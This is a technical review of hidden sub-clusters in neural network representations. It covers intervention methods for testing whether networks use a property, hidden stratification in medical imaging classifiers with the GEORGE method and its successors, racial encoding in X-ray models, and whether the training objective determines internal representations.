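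That classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design based on hand-crafted image features, rather than a neural network. Removing the tag had almost no effect on a neural network fine-tuned for the same categories, and that network's horse heatmaps formed a single group. The researchers had already found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps, but they used the method to discover that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

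Groups of heatmaps may not match the sub-clusters in a hidden layer. If they do, the network may be reaching the same label in different ways. If they don't, the sub-clusters may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the score. A network may also use a difference that heatmaps can't show. For example, red and green apples could have identical heatmaps because the same patch of skin matters for both.

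### Changing the input

To test directly whether a suspected property affects the network's output, one can alter that property and run the network again. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* with a VGG-16 network whose training images included coloured patches like those in Sohoni and colleagues' skin-lesion photographs. According to *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), only the benign training images contained patches, and inserting patches into malignant images significantly increased misdiagnosis. This shows that the network used the patches.

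Edits can change more than the intended property. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) added a black frame to photographs of skin lesions without altering the lesions, and the number of benign lesions classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228. But a black frame also darkens the picture and adds straight edges. A control edit, such as a skin-coloured frame of the same size, would help to identify which change the network responded to.

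Gradual edits provide more detail. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs was right 93.9% of the time on new photographs with the same colour pattern, but only 45.8% when the colours were swapped. They then used an image-editing model to darken an animal's fur step by step, and measured the average size of the change in the output per step.

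Darkening a dog's fur flipped the answers of both networks trained on biased data, but not the third network's. Yet the average change per step was almost as large for the third network (0.0099) as for the others (0.0109 and 0.0110). All three changes were statistically significant, so a significant response to a property doesn't mean the property determines the answer. Changing the background's brightness had a much smaller effect, at most 0.0006 per step.

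One can test a sub-cluster by editing an input and recording whether the example moves to the other sub-cluster and whether the output changes. Both can happen even if the output does not depend on the direction that separates the clusters. Suppose editing a green apple to look red moves its representation from (3, -1) to (3.5, 1), and the readout weights are (1, 0). The apple changes cluster and its score rises by 0.5, but the whole rise comes from the first coordinate, because the second, which separates the clusters, has zero weight.

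### Changing the representation

Altering the representation itself can isolate the separating direction. One can remove the information by setting the component along that direction to zero, or shift the component to the value typical of the other sub-cluster. In the earlier example with readout weights of (1, 0.5), shifting a red apple to green lowered its score from 3.5 to 2.5, while removing its colour would lower the score only to 3.

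In the penultimate layer, one can calculate without an experiment whether the network uses what a cluster encodes. The readout is linear, so any shift in the activations changes the scores by the readout weights times the shift. Earlier layers require experiments because later computation can amplify, cancel or discard a change.

#### Removal can damage other information

Removal depends on finding the right direction, and a probe may not find it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that if a property correlates with features needed for the main task, a probe for the property can rely on those features too, even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

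Suppose such a probe has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) for colour, but the true direction is (0, 1). Removing the learned direction moves a red apple from (3, 1) to (1.44, -1.08) and a green one from (3, -1) to (2.4, -1.8). With readout weights of (1, 0), both scores should have stayed at 3, but they fall to 1.44 and 2.4, so a readout that ignored colour now appears to depend on it. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore does not prove that the network used the property. Kumar and colleagues also show that repeated removal can reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance.

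Fitting the probe within a single class helps because every example then has the same label. But if, for example, red apples also tend to be larger and the network uses size, a probe for color may still be detecting size.

#### Shifting is usually more reliable

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared removal with shifting in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They altered BERT, a language model, as it chose between singular and plural verbs. They then used separate probes, not used to design the alterations, to measure completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the alteration changed the subject's grammatical number. Selectivity, in another sense of the word, is how little it disturbed the number of a different noun. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

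| Method in BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing number (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Shifting number to the other value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Both methods used the same linear classifiers, so the choice between removing and shifting probably explains most of the difference. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal works poorly because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so a representation with that information removed doesn't correspond to any possible input.

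No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep did best in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, and methods based on nonlinear probes did best in the first nine. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer method that achieved perfect completeness in two other language models and was more reliable than AlterRep on most of the paper's tests.

#### Shifts can create states that never occur

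Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all produced representations unlike those the network forms naturally. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate neurons that would otherwise stay inactive.

In one of their constructed examples, a class B input has the representation (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between classes A and B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5), and the answer changes to A, apparently as intended. But the change comes entirely from a neuron that computes

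max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This equals 0.5 for the altered input and zero for every natural example of either class, so the flip is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

Interventions move activations off a ring especially easily. On a ring with a radius of 3.16, combining the first coordinate of (3.16, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 3.16) gives a point 4.47 from the centre, outside the ring. Removing the direction between two opposite clusters moves both to the centre, where there are also no natural examples.

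Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it departs from natural representations. They also suggest projecting altered representations back towards natural ones and checking for newly active neurons. If an intervention has no effect, it may have been incomplete, or the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A separately trained probe can test whether the intervention was incomplete, but it can't always detect a second copy.

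### Changing the training data

Retraining shows which features of the data lead to a split or to its use, whereas the other interventions examine one finished network. For example, *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"* reports that Nauta and colleagues largely eliminated the patch shortcut by inserting patches into all the images. The patches then no longer indicated that a lesion was benign.

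Balancing a property across the labels, by contrast, keeps it varying but stops it from working as a shortcut. The sub-clusters may remain, because red and green apples still look different and, as the past-tense experiment shows, networks can encode a property that never helped them during training. If a split survives balancing, it can form without the property being correlated with the label. If the split disappears in several training runs on balanced data but persists in comparable runs on the original data, the imbalance probably contributed to it.

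The old and new networks must process the same test examples. Otherwise a change in the test data could look like a change in the network.

### A worked protocol for signal phase

Suppose a network classifies 2.4-second windows of heart recordings as normal or abnormal, and a middle layer separates the normal windows into two clusters. The recordings come from two clinics. One clinic starts every window at an R-peak (the heartbeat's tall spike), and the other starts every window halfway between peaks. The clusters match the clinics perfectly. They could reflect phase (where in the heartbeat the window starts), the clinics' recording devices, differences between people, or slow drift during a recording.

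**Fixing the measurements.** The investigator should use half of the people to choose the separating direction and the cut-off between the clusters, and keep the other half for everything that follows. All windows from one person must stay in the same half, and people, not windows, should count as the independent observations.

**Cut the same recordings again.** Go back to the continuous recordings and start windows at 20 evenly spaced phases, across many beats. Run them through the unchanged network. A new window comes from a real signal, so it avoids the artificial seam that would result from sliding values around within an old window. The rival explanations predict different results:

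| Explanation | Start half a beat later | Start ten minutes later, same phase | Different person, same device and phase | Same person and phase, other device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Switches cluster | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Person | Stays | Stays | Often switches | Stays |
| Device | Stays | Stays | Stays | Switches |
| Drift | Stays | Often switches | Stays, if equally far into the recording | Stays, if equally far into the recording |

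If nobody was recorded on both devices, applying one device's noise and filtering to the other's recordings is a rough substitute. Starting the window a whole beat later is a control, because it changes the window's contents but not its phase. If 4% of windows switch clusters after a whole beat and 95% after half a beat, phase is the likely cause. An intermediate figure, such as 50%, would suggest that phase combines with something else.

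A switch after half a beat might also come from a spike cut off at the window's edge. One can check this by fading the first and last tenth of a second of every window to a flat line. If the split disappears, the cut-off spike is the better explanation.

One can train a linear probe to predict cos φ and sin φ from the representations of the new windows, test it on people it has not seen, and then repeat this with the phases shuffled within each recording as a control. If the phase explanation is right, the two results should differ greatly. The control would be useless on the original windows because each recording has only one starting phase, so shuffling would change nothing.

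To test whether the network's output depends on phase, one can compare, for each recording, how much the class score varies across phases with how much it varies across whole-beat shifts. If the score varies much more across phases, the output depends on phase, but this does not yet show that the split in this layer is responsible.

**Rotate the phase in the representation.** On the first half of the people, fit

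h ≈ m + a cos φ + b sin φ

where m, a and b are lists with one number per neuron. For a new window, change its phase by Δ:

h′ = h + a [cos(φ + Δ) − cos φ] + b [sin(φ + Δ) − sin φ]

This moves the window's representation around the ring instead of through its empty centre. If heartbeats trace a more complicated loop, the fit also needs terms such as cos 2φ and sin 2φ. Phase is easier to check than most properties, because cutting the same recording Δ later gives the true representation to compare against. The altered representation should be about as close to the true one as the representations of two windows a whole beat apart are to each other. If it is much further away, the intervention has failed.

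One can then pass h′ through the remaining layers and compare the result with those of same-sized shifts in other directions that vary within the class. Replacing the whole layer with the real later representation would add no information, because the network would produce its usual output for the later window.

| New windows change the score | Rotation changes the score | Most likely interpretation |
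|---|---|---|
| No | No | The layer encodes phase, but the network doesn't use it on these recordings |
| Yes | Yes | The network uses the phase information in this layer |
| Yes | No | Phase affects the output through something the fit missed |
| No | Yes | The rotation created an unnatural state, or other effects normally cancel this one |

To test whether the fixed starts caused the split, one can train five networks on the original windows and five on windows with a new random start each time, then test all ten on the same windows, cut at the two original phases. If the fixed starts were the cause, the gap should shrink or vanish in the second group. If the networks merely pass on a difference in the input, the gap should remain in both groups. Testing the second group on randomly cut windows would be misleading, because those inputs fill the whole ring and could close the gap by themselves.

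One clinic may also see more patients with abnormal hearts, which would make phase help predict the diagnosis. Random starts remove both this correlation and the fixed phases. To separate the two effects, a third group of five networks can keep the fixed starts but train on equal shares of normal and abnormal recordings from each clinic. If their output depends less on phase but the gap remains, the correlation explains why the original network used phase, but not why the class split.

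## What does hidden structure mean for a classifier's reliability?

A classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one subclass. If nobody has labelled that subclass, the usual test results don't show the problem, which researchers call hidden stratification.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on 14 conditions in CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every case of collapsed lung in the test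 set and found that 80% had drains.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. The network's predictions of a collapsed lung were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% of the time when there wasn't.

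A collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, and the network's overall figure mostly reflects patients whose condition doctors have already found. The performance gap between treated and untreated cases suggests that the network uses the chest drain, which is part of the treatment, to recognise the condition. It doesn't prove this, since untreated collapses might also be smaller and harder to see. Editing the drains out of the images would test this more directly.

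Hidden stratification has other causes besides misleading clues like the drain. Another network detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of cases. Poor labels can also contribute. On limb X-rays, a third network had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which the dataset labeled abnormal only 60% of the time.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether clustering could find such subclasses without a radiologist. They ran k-means on the network's final features within each class and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

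### How GEORGE works

Sohoni and colleagues turned this idea into a method called GEORGE, which uses clusters first to measure hidden stratification and then to reduce it. They start from a simple model of how coarse labels arise. Each example has a list of yes-or-no attributes, Z. The attributes determine a list of numerical features, V, which vary from example to example along a bell curve. One fixed function turns the features into an image, and another computes the label:

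X = g(V), Y = h(Z)

Each combination of attributes is a subclass. Any attribute that h does not depend on is missing from the labels. For example, the attributes of a bird photograph might be the type of bird and the background, while the label records only the type of bird.

Under the model, a classifier can perform poorly on a subclass for two reasons. Some subclasses are inherently hard because they overlap with another class. Others are rare, and Sohoni and colleagues give an example in which rarity alone causes poor performance. One class has a common subclass around (4, 4) and a rare one around (-4, 2). The other class has a common subclass around (-4, -4) and a rare one around (4, -2). As the rare subclasses become rarer, the weights of a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way approach the direction (1, 1). The rare subclass at (-4, 2) then has a score of -4 + 2 = -2, which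 is on the wrong side of zero.

Weights of (-1, 4) would classify all four subclasses correctly, with scores of 12 for the first class and -12 for the second. But if the length of the weight vector is limited, the direction (1, 1) gives the common examples scores about twice as far from zero. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it fits the common examples at the expense of the rare subclasses.

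#### Why an accuracy gap implies some separation

If two subclasses had the same distribution of representations, the network would be equally accurate on both, because its output depends only on the representation. A difference in accuracy therefore means the subclasses are at least partly separable.

Suppose a class has two equally large subclasses, and the network is right on 90% of the first and 60% of the second. Then 60% of its correct answers come from the first subclass and 80% of its errors come from the second. Simply guessing "first" for every correct answer and "second" for every error would identify the subclass 65% of the time. In general, for accuracies x and y, with x the larger, this guess is right with probability

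1/2 + (x − y)/2

A difference in accuracy between two subclasses does not guarantee that they form distinct clusters, since they could be the ends of a continuous band. In the merged CIFAR-10 experiment, airplanes and dogs formed sub-clusters but did not differ in accuracy, so a sub-cluster alone is not a sign of a fault.

#### The two steps

To find approximate subclasses, GEORGE does the following:

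1. Train an ordinary network on the class labels.
2. Take the penultimate representations and reduce their dimensions with UMAP. The part of the representation that most affects the loss can serve as an additional or alternative input.
3. Cluster each class separately, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters between 2 and 10.
4. Split the clusters further to find small groups that the first pass missed, and discard splits that look spurious.

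The second step trains a new network, using the clusters as if they were true subclasses. Its objective is to minimise

max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ loss(i), summed over the n_c examples i in c

This technique, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), concentrates training on whichever cluster currently has the highest average loss. GEORGE also uses the worst cluster's performance on validation data to decide which version of the network to keep.

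Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the method needs about as much data as it would with the true subclass labels. In particular, each subclass must be normally distributed in a feature space that the researcher can recover exactly. A trained network's penultimate layer is only a substitute for that space.

### How well GEORGE works

The experiments used four datasets. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond faces are male. In a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5, and 95% of the 8s are missing. ISIC contains the skin lesions from the beginning of this report, and about half of its benign images have a coloured patch. The table gives accuracy on the worst subclass,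 or AUROC for ISIC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| MNIST with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| ISIC, no patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, biopsy needed | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On average, GEORGE cut the error on the worst subclass by 22%, compared with 51% when the true subclass labels were available. For ISIC, the 22% average uses the error on lesions that needed a biopsy. Using the lesions without patches instead would lower the average to about 19%, because GEORGE did slightly worse than ordinary training on those.

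The paper's headline gain of 22 percentage points comes from a variant of the Waterbirds experiment, where accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 60.7% to 83.3%. That variant's validation set contained more of the rare combinations than its training set, which made it easier to choose a good version of the network. In the standard experiments, the largest gains were about 13 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

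The clusters were often imprecise. On CelebA, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the features of a large pretrained image model, blond men made up at least 93% of the best-matching cluster, and accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%. The same change made results worse on the other datasets. The best features for finding subclasses therefore depend on the task, and there is no reliable way to choose them without subclass labels.

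Even crude clusters can reveal a problem. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network was 97.3% accurate overall but 76.8% accurate on the worst cluster. The cluster figure overestimates accuracy on the true worst subclass, which was 63.3%, but it is low enough to alert a developer.

Measuring performance on subgroups can matter even if retraining doesn't help. On skin lesions, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.957 overall, but 0.922 without the easy images with patches, and 0.875 on lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. If a clinic chose a single decision threshold from the overall results, the network would miss more cancers among the difficult lesions than the clinic intended.

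### What has replaced GEORGE?

GEORGE has no single successor. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several later methods, some of which need subclass labels for the validation data. The percentages are again accuracies on the worst subclass.

| Method | Subclass labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
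| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Just train twice | Validation only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation only | 92.1% | 86.9% |

ExMap clusters heatmaps of what drove the network's decisions, much as spectral relevance analysis does. Garg and colleagues' neural classification trees send correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, then train a separate output for each. This uses the same link between errors and subclasses as GEORGE's separability argument. The hard branch received 82% of landbirds on water, but only 47% of benign lesions without patches.

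"Just train twice" retrains the network with more weight on examples that an early version got wrong. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the readout, on data balanced between subclasses. Its success suggests that an ordinary network's penultimate layer often already contains the information needed to classify examples from rare subclasses, but that the readout weights it badly.

Many of these figures come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. ExMap even beats group DRO with true labels on Waterbirds, probably because the set-ups differ. The later methods still have a large advantage over GEORGE on both datasets. This advantage does not extend to ISIC, where no method beats ordinary training by more than 0.005 in AUROC on either difficult group.

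Researchers still use GEORGE as a baseline. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports a method for tabular data that beat GEORGE with two, four, six and eight clusters per class. With k-means, its average worst-group accuracy was about 9 to 24 points higher on five benchmarks. But this version of GEORGE used a fixed number of clusters, while the original chose the number automatically.

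#### Finding weak groups in real X-rays

To measure hidden structure, newer work often clusters features from a separate model. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a network that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They used the network's predictions and features from CLIP to divide 22,281 test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and race.

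The network's accuracy on a group differed significantly from its accuracy on the remaining images in 11 of the 15 groups. Its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that it detected, differed significantly in seven groups. So a method designed to find weak groups also returned some with no clear weakness.

The widest gap comes partly from the clustering method. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the network classified nearly every heart as enlarged, so it was right about 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the others. The clustering used the network's predictions, so it could group images with high scores even if they had nothing else in common. Bissoto and colleagues could not link this group to any recorded property of the patients or images.

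A second weak group was more informative because it contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining with group DRO, using membership in this group as the only subclass label, raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering a network's representations could miss important failures, because training encourages the network to discard irrelevant variation, such as how an image was taken. Networks often retain such variation, as the coloured patches show, but they are not guaranteed to. Finding no cluster is therefore weak evidence that a network is reliable.

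### Race in medical images

Hidden structure can also include sensitive information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although clinicians could not. This shows that the images contain the information, but not whether a network trained only to detect disease keeps it.

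Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a probe to predict race from the representations of a network trained on disease labels. The AUROC for race was 0.64 on images from the same hospital and 0.62 on images from another, so race was decodable, but only modestly. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUROC for race to 0.59 on images from the other hospital, but did not reduce it on images from the same hospital. Cropping barely affected diagnosis (0.738 versus 0.742).

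Networks can predict race more accurately from some medical images than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and seemingly through other characteristics that differed between racial groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) also found that features differed more between racial groups in a general-purpose X-ray model than in a network trained for specific diseases.

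#### Does encoding race lead to biased decisions?

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that the penultimate layers of disease classifiers for X-rays, eye images and skin images contained substantial demographic information, and links this to unequal performance between groups.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, are more cautious, because a network may encode race without using it. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, small differences between racial groups remained in the representations after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so they had probably learned little or no racial shortcut. The underdiagnosis of Black patients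 reported in earlier work also tended to disappear when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and disease.

A more informative test than probing one network would be to change how strongly a network encodes race and see whether its errors change too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) takes roughly this approach, measuring the correlation between the strength of encoding and unfairness. However, training a network to encode an attribute more or less strongly could also change other things about the network.

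*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence and separates two kinds of unequal performance. A network might be worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in one group, which would lower that group's AUROC. Or it might distinguish them equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores overall.

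Suppose that in one group of patients, the healthy have a mean score of 0 and the sick have a mean score of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a decision threshold of 1.2, the network raises a false alarm for 12% of the healthy patients. If all the scores in a second group are 0.4 higher, the AUROC is the same, but the false-alarm rate is 21%.

Lotfinia and colleagues found this second pattern. They trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on frozen features from nine existing models and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No classifier had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital, but the false-alarm rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the condition at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

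The pattern also appeared with race-balanced training data, and even with features from a network with random weights. Error rates can therefore be unequal without the network having learned to represent race. The classifiers may still have used race-related information, since random layers preserve much of their input. The AUROCs may also have been unequal, because the tests at the first hospital would typically have missed differences smaller than about 0.08.

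Based on these studies, being able to decode race from a network is a reason to investigate, but poor evidence of bias on its own. Comparing racial groups' error rates at the actual decision threshold is more useful, and it can reveal inequality whether or not race is decodable. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining the network.

### Practical benefits

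The same extra information can make a network useful for tasks beyond its original labels, as when BioCLIP 2 distinguishes young animals from adults. Nguyen and Kornblith found indirect evidence for this benefit. Squared-error loss weakened subclass clusters in the last layers and also led to much poorer clusters on new image collections. However, the lower learning rate in those experiments could explain both effects.

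Networks can also get such information without labels. A network trained without labels on all of ImageNet formed purer clusters on new image collections than networks trained on smaller labelled subsets. When both kinds of network were trained on the same images, however, the one trained with labels did better on pet breeds and car models.

Sub-clusters can also reveal subtypes that nobody has labelled. In 70% of runs on the skin lesions, GEORGE split the benign images without patches into distinct clusters. In one cluster, at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. In 60% of runs on handwritten digits, GEORGE divided the 7s into two writing styles. The biopsy result is more impressive because it matches a medical record that the network never received. Subclass labels found this way could also improve adversarial robustness, since training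 on true subclass labels prevents feature averaging.

A third use is finding mislabelled training data. Sohoni and colleagues suggest inspecting a few examples from each cluster instead of every image. If a small set of trustworthy examples is available, a cluster that contains almost none of them is suspicious. Someone who knows how common the rarest genuine subclass is could also discard any smaller clusters on which the network performs poorly.

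When the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels, a version of GEORGE that discarded small clusters still improved performance on the worst subclass, by 3 points on MNIST and 4 on ISIC. This worked only when each class had fewer wrong labels than examples in its smallest subclass. They did not try it on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land make up only 1% of the data, because a genuine subclass that small is hard to tell from a group of mislabeled examples.

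Clustering might expose deliberate tampering. Suppose an attacker adds a small sticker to photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". These photographs look unlike the rest of the "speed limit" class, so they could well form their own cluster. But the network may easily learn to label stickered photographs as the attacker did. A search for clusters with many errors would then miss them, and someone would have to look at the images to find them.

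## Does the training objective determine what a network learns?

Training computes the loss from the network's outputs on the training examples, so the loss directly constrains only those outputs. How the network behaves on new examples and how its hidden layers represent any example are separate questions. People often conflate these questions when they argue about what the objective determines.

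The training objective nearly determines which class a network predicts for each training example. With cross-entropy, every misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. A network with an average loss of 0.01 can therefore misclassify at most about 1.4% of the training examples, whatever its hidden layers contain.

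### Equal test scores, different behaviour

An ordinary test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed how much such a test can miss in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on the test.

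In one experiment, 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50,000 images, chance in which images were chosen would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

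The same thing happened with less artificial changes. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT did about equally well on a standard test of rating how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between how strongly they associated professions with men or women and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

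D'Amour and colleagues found faults that changed from one training run to the next, although the data and the procedure stayed the same. The problem with chest drains is different. If drains help to predict a collapsed lung in the training data, any network that fits those data as well as possible will use them, so retraining would reproduce the fault.

### Different internals, identical outputs

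Two networks can also agree on every possible input and still have different hidden layers. Take a penultimate representation h and a readout that computes Wh + b. Replace h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and W by WA⁻¹. The scores are then

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) + b = Wh + b

so nothing changes on any example, old or new. Suppose the red and green apples are at (3, 1) and (3, -1), with readout weights of (1, 0.5), and A divides the second coordinate by 10. The apples move to (3, 0.1) and (3, -0.1), and the readout weights become (1, 5). The scores are still 3.5 and 2.5. The gap between the colours has shrunk to a tenth of its size, but colour affects the answer exactly as much as before.

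An invertible matrix can stretch or shrink a gap but can't close it, since two different points never land on the same spot. Closing or opening a gap requires another kind of change, which is to add something the readout ignores:

W(h + v) + b = Wh + b, whenever Wv = 0

The added vector v can be different for every input. Suppose the readout weights are (1, 0) and the network represents every apple as the point (3, 0). Adding (0, 1) to every red apple's representation and (0, -1) to every green one's splits the class into two points, and subtracting the same vectors merges them again. No test of the network's outputs could detect either change, because the readout gives the second coordinate zero weight.

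The algebra doesn't guarantee that the earlier layers can produce the new representation. But in a layer of ReLU neurons, some changes that leave the network's output exactly the same are easy to make. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, or add a neuron that responds only to red apples and give it outgoing weights of zero.

#### When the outputs reveal more

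A readout with more classes than neurons may use every direction of the layer, and the outputs then constrain the representation much more tightly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem about this case. Suppose two networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and the representations and readout weights of one of them vary in every direction of the layer. Then the two representations differ only by an invertible matrix, so any two examples with different representations in one network also have different representations in the other. The theorem can apply to a layer of 768 neurons when there are 1,000 classes, but not when there are two.

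However, the outputs have to match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks that arrange the classes differently but give nearly all the probability to the same label. The arrangement then affects only the tiny probabilities of the other labels, which barely change the loss. As the researchers lengthened the readout weights, the average KL divergence between the two networks' predictions (zero if they are identical) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have unrelated representations.

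#### Elephants in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every possible solution for a simple network with one hidden layer and no activation function, so that its output is W₂W₁x. Among the solutions with the lowest possible error, the hidden representations can take almost any form. In one example, the network places items in a hierarchy of categories, and Braun and colleagues chose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

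They then asked which additional requirements would rule out such arrangements. Good performance on new data doesn't, because it depends only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how the two layers share the work. Resistance to noise in the input doesn't either, for the same reason. Resistance to noise in the weights does. Random errors in W₁ and W₂ raise the expected loss by an amount proportional to

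‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs. W₁X contains all the hidden representations, so a network that withstands this noise best keeps both its representations and its readout weights small. The apples suggest why. If the readout's weight on colour is off by 0.1, the score of an apple at (3, 1) shifts by 0.1, while an apple at (3, 0) is unaffected.

Minimizing this sum fixes the hidden representations up to rotation and reflection, so it also fixes all distances between examples. If the network also fits its targets exactly, every example in a class has the same representation.

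Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons trained on handwritten digits. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. But they had to search for this arrangement, whereas ordinary training from small starting weights had produced representations that followed the digit classes. The labels therefore allow many more representations than training usually produces.

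### Is leftover structure just unfinished training?

One can argue that the objective does determine the representation, because it usually includes a penalty on large weights as well as the label loss. The result for minimum-norm solutions suggests that this penalty could determine the parts of the representation that the labels do not. Any remaining sub-clusters would then be a sign that training had stopped too early.

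*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) provides the best support for this view. It proves that in very deep ResNets and transformers, every global minimum of the loss plus weight penalty is close to complete neural collapse, and gets closer as depth increases. The theorem's measure of within-class variation counts every direction in the layer, so the result also limits wide gaps that the usual NC1 would miss.

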